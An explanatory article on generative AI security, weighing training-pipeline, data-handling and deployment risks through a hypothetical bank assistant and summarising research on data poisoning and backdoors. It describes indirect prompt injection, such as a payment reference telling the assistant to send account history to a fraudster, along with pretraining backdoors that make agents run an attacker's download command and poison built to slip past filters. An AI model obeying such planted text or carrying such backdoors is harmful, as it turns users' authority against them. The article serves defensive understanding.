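# Which security risks in generative AI deserve priority: training pipelines, data handling or deployment

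## What parts does a generative AI system have, and where can each be attacked?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content resembling the material it learned from. The best-known systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous collections of text to predict what comes next. Companies build them into chatbots, coding tools and customer services. LLMs share the weaknesses of all software, such as stolen passwords, careless settings and bugs. They also have weaknesses of their own, because their behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and because they receive instructions in the same ordinary language as the documents they work on.

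An attacker can target a generative AI system in three places. The training pipeline is the data, software, machines and people that turn raw data into a finished model. Data handling is how an organisation stores private data, controls access to it and prevents leaks, whether the data is in a training set, a user's question, a log or a connected document. Deployment is the running model together with its instructions, documents, tools, permissions and users.

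Security teams have limited money and attention, so someone has to decide which part of a generative AI system to protect first. A month spent vetting training data, for example, delays work on restricting what the finished product may do. The decision is harder because the parts fail in different ways. A corrupted training set can affect every product that uses the model, and the corruption may go unnoticed until someone triggers it. Leaked data, such as a bank statement, cannot be made private again. A hijacked assistant may do its damage within a minute, perhaps to only one customer, and its operator can then switch it off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's classification of attacks on AI, measures risk by how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. It does not set a tolerable level of risk, because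 that depends on the use.

### A bank's assistant, from raw data to retirement

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant in its app. It licenses a model from a developer, the company that trained it, and runs a copy on its own servers. This makes the bank the deployer, the party that builds the model into a product. The assistant uses the bank's policy documents to answer questions, looks up the customer's account, opens payment disputes and sends messages on the customer's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative AI divides development and deployment among several organisations more often than older, predictive AI does. As a result, the party that suffers from a flaw often cannot fix it.

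The number of stages in a generative AI system's lifecycle is a matter of preference. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32, starting a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. Six stages are enough for the bank.

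The developer first collects text such as web pages, books, code and forum posts. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get something into that collection. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace the text there. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems and may need to control only a small share of the data. The developer can remove the poisoned pages before training starts if it can find them. The bank can do nothing at this stage and will probably never learn what the collection contained, since few developers publish the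 details.

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the collected text. What it learns is stored as a huge set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Tampering with the training run generally requires an insider or an intruder on the training machines. Even without an attacker, pretraining can lead to memorisation, in which the model stores passages so closely that someone can extract them. Rare passages and heavily duplicated ones carry the most risk, and larger models are more prone to memorisation. Someone with only chat access may later extract a phone number by typing the words that preceded it in the original text. The surest remedy is to retrain without the passage, which only the developer can do.

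A pretrained model continues text; it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent using example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. This stage uses far less data than pretraining, and people write or judge much of it, which changes who can attack. Someone who writes example answers can slip in a hidden instruction, and someone who ranks answers can favour bad ones. Batzolis and colleagues class both as insiders, who corrupt the training signal as they create it. Some developers also gather this data from large numbers of outside contributors, which makes such attacks easier still.

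The bank also does some post-training when it trains its copy further on transcripts of past customer chats. For that step the bank is a developer and must fix any problems itself. The model may memorise customers' details from the transcripts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that even benign extra training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the process rewards doing the task and does nothing to preserve caution.

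After training, the developer packages the weights with the code that loads them and publishes the bundle, perhaps on a public hub. The bundle, its software packages and the outside services around it make up the bank's supply chain. A downloaded model can carry program code that runs as soon as the bank loads it, and a tampered add-on can change the model's behaviour without altering the main weights. The attacker needs control of a hub account, a software package or the delivery channel. Attackers can also exploit compression. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression by widely used methods. At this stage, the bank can check the developer's digital signature, where one exists, and replace a tampered file with a clean copy, but it cannot inspect the weights for corruption the way an engineer reads source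 code.

Customers first use the assistant at deployment. At this stage, the bank writes standing instructions for the assistant and adds retrieval, which fetches relevant documents at the time of use and places them in the model's input. The bank also connects the tools for accounts, disputes and messages, which make the assistant an agent, a model that can take actions. For each question, the bank's software combines the instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved documents and the tools' output into one text for the model, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

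Prompt injection exploits the flaw by supplying text that the model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's result. Suppose a fraudster pays a customer one penny and writes in the payment reference that the assistant should send the account's recent history to a certain address. When the customer asks about recent payments, the assistant fetches them, and the fraudster's sentence becomes part of the model's input. If the model follows it, the fraudster has used the customer's authority without a password. Security engineers call a system tricked in this way a confused deputy, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider it the most dangerous pattern in agents.

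In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malicious software. A successful jailbreak makes a chatbot without tools produce harmful text, and may make an agent take a harmful action. The developer can train the model to resist both jailbreaks and injections, while the bank can filter inputs, delete planted text and limit what the tools may do. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that the available defences did not fully protect against indirect injection, and suggested that designers plan for successful attacks.

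During maintenance, the assistant accumulates logs and perhaps memories of earlier conversations. Updates arrive through a channel the bank already trusts, often without review. A developer may use customers' ratings as new training data, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can pass from the end of the cycle back to its beginning this way. Even after the bank retires the assistant, attackers can use access keys that still work, extract data from old weights, or register the abandoned model name and impersonate the model. The bank can make some repairs itself, such as deleting a false memory or narrowing a permission, but it depends on the developer to retrain the base model.

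Batzolis and colleagues argue that the deployer is responsible for the assistant's conduct but usually cannot see the decisions made upstream, and that deployment controls alone can seldom repair a corrupted model. They base this on existing literature and rules, not new measurements. Deployment controls can still limit the damage. A bank can treat the model as an untrusted component, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend, and an assistant with no permission to move money cannot move any, even if the model is corrupted.

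### Sorting the attacks

Security engineers traditionally sort harm into three categories. Confidentiality fails when someone gets information they have no right to. Integrity fails when the system behaves as an attacker wants. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get timely service, for instance because somebody floods the assistant with very long questions, which may also increase the bank's computing bill. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, misuse, for attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The victims of misuse may be people who have never dealt with the bank.

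These headings describe damage well but are a poor guide to spending, because one attack can fall under several. Indirect prompt injection, for example, can expose data, distort answers or block a service. It is more practical to sort attacks by what failed first: the process of building the model, the safekeeping of private data, or control over the running system. The table applies that rule to the bank's case.

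| Part | Attack | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | How many users it reaches | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Influence over a training source, or a role in writing or rating examples | As long as the model stays in use; further training may not remove it | Potentially all users of every product that relies on the model; for a backdoor, cases where the trigger appears | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model |
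| Training pipeline | Tampered model file or update | Control of a hub account, package or delivery channel | Until someone replaces the file | Users of every deployer that installs it | The publisher and each deployer |
| Training pipeline | Theft of the weights | Entry to a machine that stores them | Permanent | No user directly; the thief can study the model for further attacks | Nobody, once the copy is out |
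| Data handling | Extraction of memorised text | Ability to query the model | The weakness lasts as long as the weights; the disclosure is permanent | People whose details were in the training data | Whoever trained on the data |
| Data handling | Leak from logs, memories or badly restricted documents | An insider's or user's account with too much access | The gap lasts until someone closes it; the disclosure is permanent | Anyone whose records the store holds | The deployer |
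| Deployment | Jailbreak | A user's account | One conversation, repeatable until someone blocks the method | The attacker's own session, plus whoever the output harms | The developer and the deployer |
| Deployment | Indirect prompt injection | Control of text that the assistant will read | While the text remains; some actions are irreversible | Users whose requests bring the text in | The deployer, with help from the developer |
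| Deployment | Poisoned retrieval store | Ability to add or edit a document | Until someone removes the document | Users who ask about its subject | The deployer |
| Deployment | Flooding with costly requests | Ability to query the system | Usually the length of the attack | All users of that service | The deployer |

The entries give the usual case. An injection that writes a false memory, for example, can outlast the conversation that brought it in.

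Several of these attacks cross the boundaries. If someone edits a policy document so that the assistant sends customers to a fake login page, practitioners call it poisoning, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The effect starts when the assistant retrieves the document and stops when the bank deletes it, which is why Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under indirect prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang find the word "poisoning" insufficient on its own because people apply it to pretraining data, retrieval documents, tool descriptions, memories and even monitoring logs.

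A leaked log is the reverse case. It happens in a running system, but the model may have worked correctly, and better training would not have helped. The bank failed to protect its customers' conversations. No single privacy measure covers every kind of leak. Preventing memorisation does not stop a search function from returning documents the customer has no right to see, and a password that an engineer left in the assistant's standing instructions can leak even if the search function has strict rules.

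Backdoors and memorisation both begin in training and appear when the model is used. A backdoor belongs with the pipeline because removing it means changing the model. Memorised text may also require retraining, but it belongs with data handling because the harm is a disclosure. The penny payment is a deployment attack, even though it ends in a loss of confidentiality, because the bank's records were in order until the assistant followed a stranger's instructions.

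### Attack and accident

Security here means protection against deliberate attack and against disclosure or action that nobody authorised. Unauthorised disclosure or action can happen without an attacker, for example when a wrong setting shows one customer another's statement. If the assistant misquotes an interest rate because it mixed up two documents, the bank has a quality problem, which falls outside the definition. The same wrong number is the result of an attack if someone planted a false document. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang draw a similar line at the data stage, between passive contamination, such as outdated facts that got in by accident, and active poisoning.

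Published classifications differ on whether to include failures that occur without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures, inaccuracy among them. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts bias and hallucination (a model's fluent but false statements) as risks to data security because both can come from defective training data. Despite its title, it leaves memorisation and the extraction of training data to an earlier survey. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list from the security community OWASP includes misinformation, which a model can also produce without an attacker. Anyone comparing such a list with a count of attacks first has to remove the accidental failures.

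## How much poisoned training data does it take to corrupt a model?

For years researchers described the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. An experiment would poison, say, 0.1% of the pretraining text and test whether the model picked up the planted behaviour. This made large models look safer than small ones, because developers train large models on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, might learn from 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

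Outsiders can alter some of the data a developer collects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten popular datasets and describes two attacks that guarantee malicious examples will be included. Both work because many curators don't publish a fixed copy of their dataset, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. An attacker could potentially have changed up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The team supplied integrity checks for the most popular downloading tool and knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. The findings left open how much altered text an attacker would need to corrupt a model.

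### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters at all. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

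The attack was meant to plant a simple behaviour in the model, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents.

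The share of poison in the largest training set was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. If *n* documents have an average length of *L* tokens, their share of a corpus of *D* tokens is *nL/D*. An attacker who needs a fixed share has to increase *n* as *D* grows, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant them and no extra work.

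Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The trigger probably helps too. Clean documents almost never contain it, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned to produce after it.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success better than the share did. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

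The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch language. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Curves fitted to the fine-tuning results suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows, though the team warns that small changes in the data can produce a different equation.

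The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only with respect to dataset size. It still depends on the model, the behaviour and the training settings, so 250 is not a general safety threshold. In the GPT-3.5 tests, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

The main experiment also has limits that matter when deciding what to protect. The researchers tested an attack that produces gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but gibberish is a nuisance and doesn't steal anything. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with a leading commercial model. The team had also not shown a complete attack, because commercial models go through post-training before anyone uses them.

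### What clean training does to a backdoor

The same researchers found that backdoors fade with further training on clean data. After the German-switching backdoor in Pythia had reached almost 100% success, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero when 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones.

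In a more direct test, Souly and colleagues simulated alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave acceptably, by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would use such well-matched examples only if ordinary safety training happened to include them.

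Souly and colleagues cite earlier results that differ on whether backdoors survive later training, and they call the evidence inconclusive. In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived post-training, but most jailbreak backdoors did not. In another 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models from Anthropic, and the backdoors withstood safety training, particularly in larger models.

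### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only a model's pretraining text, put the model through clean post-training and tested the finished agent, which turns users' requests into terminal commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Because the attacker could change that program at any time, this one behaviour would give lasting access to every machine on which it was triggered.

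The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 0.1% of the text was poisoned. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. The team then post-trained the models in three stages, all on clean data, using example answers (including safety examples), then preferences between answers, then rewards for completing terminal tasks correctly.

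The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary file path that a user at a particular company might well type, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to show the agent, for instance on a web page it reads. The researchers had the agent answer each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. By that measure, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Post-training barely changed the first figure, which was 92.0% after the first stage, while the second fell from 13.1% to 10.5%.

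The success rate over 32 tries is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but a poor guide to what happens in one session. On a single try, the success rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Successes were also concentrated on particular requests. In one run with the rare trigger, the single-try rate was 3.96%. If every try on every request had had that chance, at least one of 32 tries would have succeeded about 73% of the time (1 − 0.9604³²). The actual figure was 20.0%, so most requests were nearly safe and a minority were much more exposed.

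With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied widely. At 1.7 billion, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small sizes. They also point out that many developers now add a stage of high-quality text late in pretraining, whose effect on poisoning nobody has measured.

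Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of clean terminal requests after post-training, and did so in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-trigger test's tasks when the trigger was removed. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The design of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The team tried two kinds, and with the ordinary trigger the weaker reached 3.2% and the stronger 92.7%. The number of poisoned documents is therefore of little use without a description of what they were meant to teach.

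At lower rates the attack nearly disappeared. Hu and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter experiment with the rare trigger and less poison, with one run at each level:

| Share of poison | Tokens | Documents | Success in 32 tries | Success on one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

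The smallest dose did slightly better than the middle one, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. Its success rate was still above zero, and the command never appeared on these tasks without the trigger. At a rate of 0.07%, a million encounters with the trigger would produce about 700 compromised commands, but an attacker who wanted one particular victim would find the method almost useless.

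In further single runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never issued the command at any of the model sizes tried, with either trigger. The comparison with the earlier result isn't quite fair, because these documents were much shorter and held about 50,000 tokens in total, roughly an eighth of the earlier amount. But document length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. If the number of documents alone decided the outcome, these figures should be close together. Chance may account for part of the gap, since each figure comes from one run.

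### How much planted text gets through

In all these experiments, the poison was already in the training set. On the real web, planted text first has to reach a page that a crawler visits, survive the conversion from web page to plain text, and pass the developer's quality filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that text planted in public comments on web pages would make it through. They inserted the text into stored copies of pages, not live sites.

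The estimate multiplies three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, 3.4% carried comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

So planted comments could end up in the training text from about one in 750 of the archive's pages. The filters removed most of them, but the pages that survived would still outnumber those from Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. At a rate of one in 750, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final set. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. They also concede that websites may block automated comments in ways a stored page doesn't show,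 and that commercial developers may filter differently. Planting text in advertisements failed because the text never appeared in the crawled pages.

The researchers then measured how such text affects a model, using planted comments that had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival. They checked which company's name led the model to assign a higher probability to an otherwise identical statement. A pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poisoned data gave the favoured company the higher probability 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean example answers reduced the gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6.

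Larger models lost more of the shift after this training than smaller ones. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' agents showed the opposite trend, and the two studies covered overlapping ranges of model size, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

### Switched off or removed

Poison can also enter during post-training, where a few dozen examples can be enough to corrupt a model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. That count is similar to the 50 to 90 examples found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although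 the behaviour was different.

The team then trained the models on clean preference data using two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to score answers, then trains the main model to score well. Both methods reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero at every size.

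Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training had switched the backdoor off without removing it. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but it worked on the larger models when the example answers had also been poisoned. The evidence from DPO is less striking because poisoned preferences alone could achieve most of the effect. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success on the smallest model, and splitting the same total between the two stages raised that to 100%. In a third test, a clean DPO stage came between the poisoned examples and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not return. Clean training can therefore leave a backdoor dormant or disable it well enough that later poisoning cannot revive it, and a developer who tests only the finished model cannot tell which has happened.

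### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments used about half a million poisoned tokens at their lowest or only successful dose, so they are easier to compare by token count than by percentage. The figure for Graf and colleagues comes from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 52 billion tokens.

| Experiment | Model size | Poisoned tokens | Planted behaviour | Result before clean post-training | Result after it |
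|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked | Not tested on these models |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 | Running an attacker's command after a rare trigger | 0.1% of requests in 32 tries | 1.4% of requests in 32 tries |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | Preferring one company, with no trigger | 11.2 points above a clean model | 2.3 points above a clean model |

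Some of these behaviours are harder to learn than others. To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop writing normally. Issuing one exact command is harder, especially in a conversation format that never appeared in the model's poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' agent hardly showed its backdoor right after pretraining because it had not yet learned how to act as an agent. Clean training then taught it to do so, which also allowed the backdoor to appear.

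The content of the clean training also matters. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model willing to answer harmful requests, then trained it on data about refusing them. Souly and colleagues planted one that made the model answer in German, then trained it on English answers. In both cases the later training contradicted the poison, and the backdoor weakened. The agent's post-training covered using a terminal and refusing obvious harms, but apparently included little that contradicted the planted rule. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they didn't test separately. They suggest that the model learned the content of their documents as a fact about the world, and that training in tool use didn't change it. If this explanation is right, a developer should expect post-training to remove backdoors that resemble known misbehaviour and miss those that look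 like routine work.

The presence of a trigger may explain the opposite trends with model size. A general preference between two companies affects many ordinary answers, so clean examples can counteract it, whereas a rule tied to a trigger has no effect until the trigger appears. A larger model may be better both at learning the behavior shown in clean examples and at keeping a rare exception separate. Testing this explanation would require varying model size and the presence of a trigger together under one post-training recipe, which no experiment has yet done.

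A theory from September 2026 helps to separate two questions that people often confuse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text, with no backdoor involved. They defined the damage Δ as the relative rise in perplexity compared with a matching clean model, and found that it roughly follows a power law:

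Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are numbers that depend on the model and the length of training. A theory in which error varies smoothly with the weights would predict *a* = 2. A small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Clean training had brought the model close to its best point, where the error curve is flat, so the error grows only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers. The proposed reason is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal, so limiting their influence to keep poison out also loses some of that signal.

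In the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent also depends on how plentiful the data is. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when data and model dimensions grow at the same rate, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is ample. With *q* = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so removing nine-tenths of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second. The model is a form of linear regression, so its exact values should not be assumed to apply to a chatbot.

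The distinction between the share and the number of poisoned examples still applies. Damage to general quality depends on the share of bad data, and at 0.00016% it would be negligible under any plausible law relating the two. A backdoor depends on how often the model sees the trigger together with the planted behaviour, and tests on clean text never include the inputs it affects. So even if a trace of bad data does no measurable harm to quality, a developer can't conclude from this that the model is safe.

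### Claimed cases outside the laboratory

Stories of real poisoning are harder to assess, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat planted text without having trained on it. In one widely repeated account from 2025, someone hid instructions in public code repositories, and a DeepSeek model later followed them when a user typed a matching phrase. This would be a training-data backdoor in a commercial product if the instructions had entered the model's weights, but if the chatbot had found them during a search, it would be indirect prompt injection, which would not have changed the weights.

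A screenshot of the conversation cannot show whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A better test would run the model without an internet connection, try the phrase and several close variants, and then repeat this on a version whose training ended before the text went online. Outsiders can run the first part of this test because DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models. They cannot check whether the repositories were in the training data, because the company has not published it. The case should count as evidence of successful training poisoning only if the behaviour appears offline in the later version and not in the earlier one.

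The Pravda network poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. It is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, and some analysts suspect that its operators write more for crawlers than for readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests, and that several had cited the network's articles. A citation suggests that the chatbot fetched the page while composing its answer. Training on the articles could also have had an effect, but Graf and colleagues' results suggest that it could be hard to detect, because post-training could remove most of it and leave a shift of only a few points in the probability a model assigns to a claim. They also found that when a developer uses a model to rewrite web text before training, about two-thirds of planted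 propaganda claims keep their meaning, while gibberish loses its effect.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to serve corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Its anonymous organisers describe themselves as AI industry insiders. The announcement is evidence of their motive, but not of any effect on a model. The 250-document result is also little evidence that the campaign would work, because that experiment planted one behaviour behind one trigger, while Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. General damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so the organisers would need enough material to remain a noticeable part of the corpus after filtering. Damage on that scale should also show up in the developer's ordinary quality tests.

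## Can poisoned data or a corrupted model be detected and repaired?

A developer can counter poisoning by controlling where its data comes from, searching the collected dataset, examining the finished model for hidden behaviour, or training the model further to remove that behaviour. Acting early is easier, because deleting a document before training takes almost no effort, while undoing its effect afterwards may mean repeating the whole training run. Most deployers get involved too late to act before training. The bank with the customer assistant receives a finished model, so it can examine the weights and perhaps train them further, but it has no dataset to search.

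### Controlling where the data comes from

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. In its simplest form, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when it first checks the file, and computes it again before training. Changing even one character changes the hash, so this check catches an attacker who buys an expired web domain and replaces pages listed in a dataset. It doesn't detect a page that was poisoned before the first hash, because matching hashes show only that the text hasn't changed since then.

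A record of sources is more useful after poisoning is discovered. If a developer learns that one forum or contractor supplied poisoned data, it can use the record to remove everything from that source, including documents that no filter would recognise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI programme on backdoors, recommends careful data sourcing and provenance checks as one layer of defence among several. It concedes that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it relies on.

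### Filtering, and the base-rate problem

Take the 13-billion-parameter model from the pretraining experiment. Its 260 billion tokens come to about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and 250 of those are poisoned. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones:

poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

clean documents flagged: 155,000,000 × 0.001 = 155,000

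share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 248 ÷ 155,248 ≈ 0.16%

Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When a test looks for something very rare, even an accurate one produces mostly false alarms. An employee who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than 2,500 hours to check them all, and would find a poisoned one about every ten hours.

But the developer can discard everything the filter flags without reading it. That removes a thousandth of the corpus, which hardly matters unless the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of text, such as a minority language. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiment. To get 250 past the filter, the attacker would have to place 25,000, a hundred times as many as without it. If Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments holds, and the two kinds of filter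 work independently, the attacker would have to try nearly 20 million pages instead of nearly 200,000.

The 99% is the doubtful part of this calculation. Developers can test a filter only on poison they already know about, and an attacker with a similar filter can keep rewriting a document until it passes. If one version passes, 249 others like it probably will too, and the hundredfold advantage disappears.

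Random spot checks are impractical at this scale, since a reader would have to read about 620,000 documents to expect to find a single poisoned one. They make more sense in fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller and poisoned examples usually make up a larger share of it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate 100 random training conversations on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These counts are very small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

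### Poison that looks harmless

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data that contains almost nothing for a filter to recognise. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to prompts from a standard set of 52,000. They then deleted any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns linked to the subject, or in which a second model detected any favourable sentiment in three readings. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one typical item, the prompt asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°".

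Other models trained on these answers picked up the preference anyway. The team asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the subject. They tried 11 defences on the dataset, some of them unrealistically strong. In one, they gave a filtering model a full description of the attack, including its target, but it still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After training on what was left, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan 64% of the time, compared with 80% when the team removed a tenth of the examples at random. By contrast, on a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd word as the trigger, both a word-frequency filter and a model-based one caught every poisoned example.

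Having another model paraphrase every answer helped in some cases. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on real poisoned samples, which an ordinary defender would not have, stopped one attack out of four.

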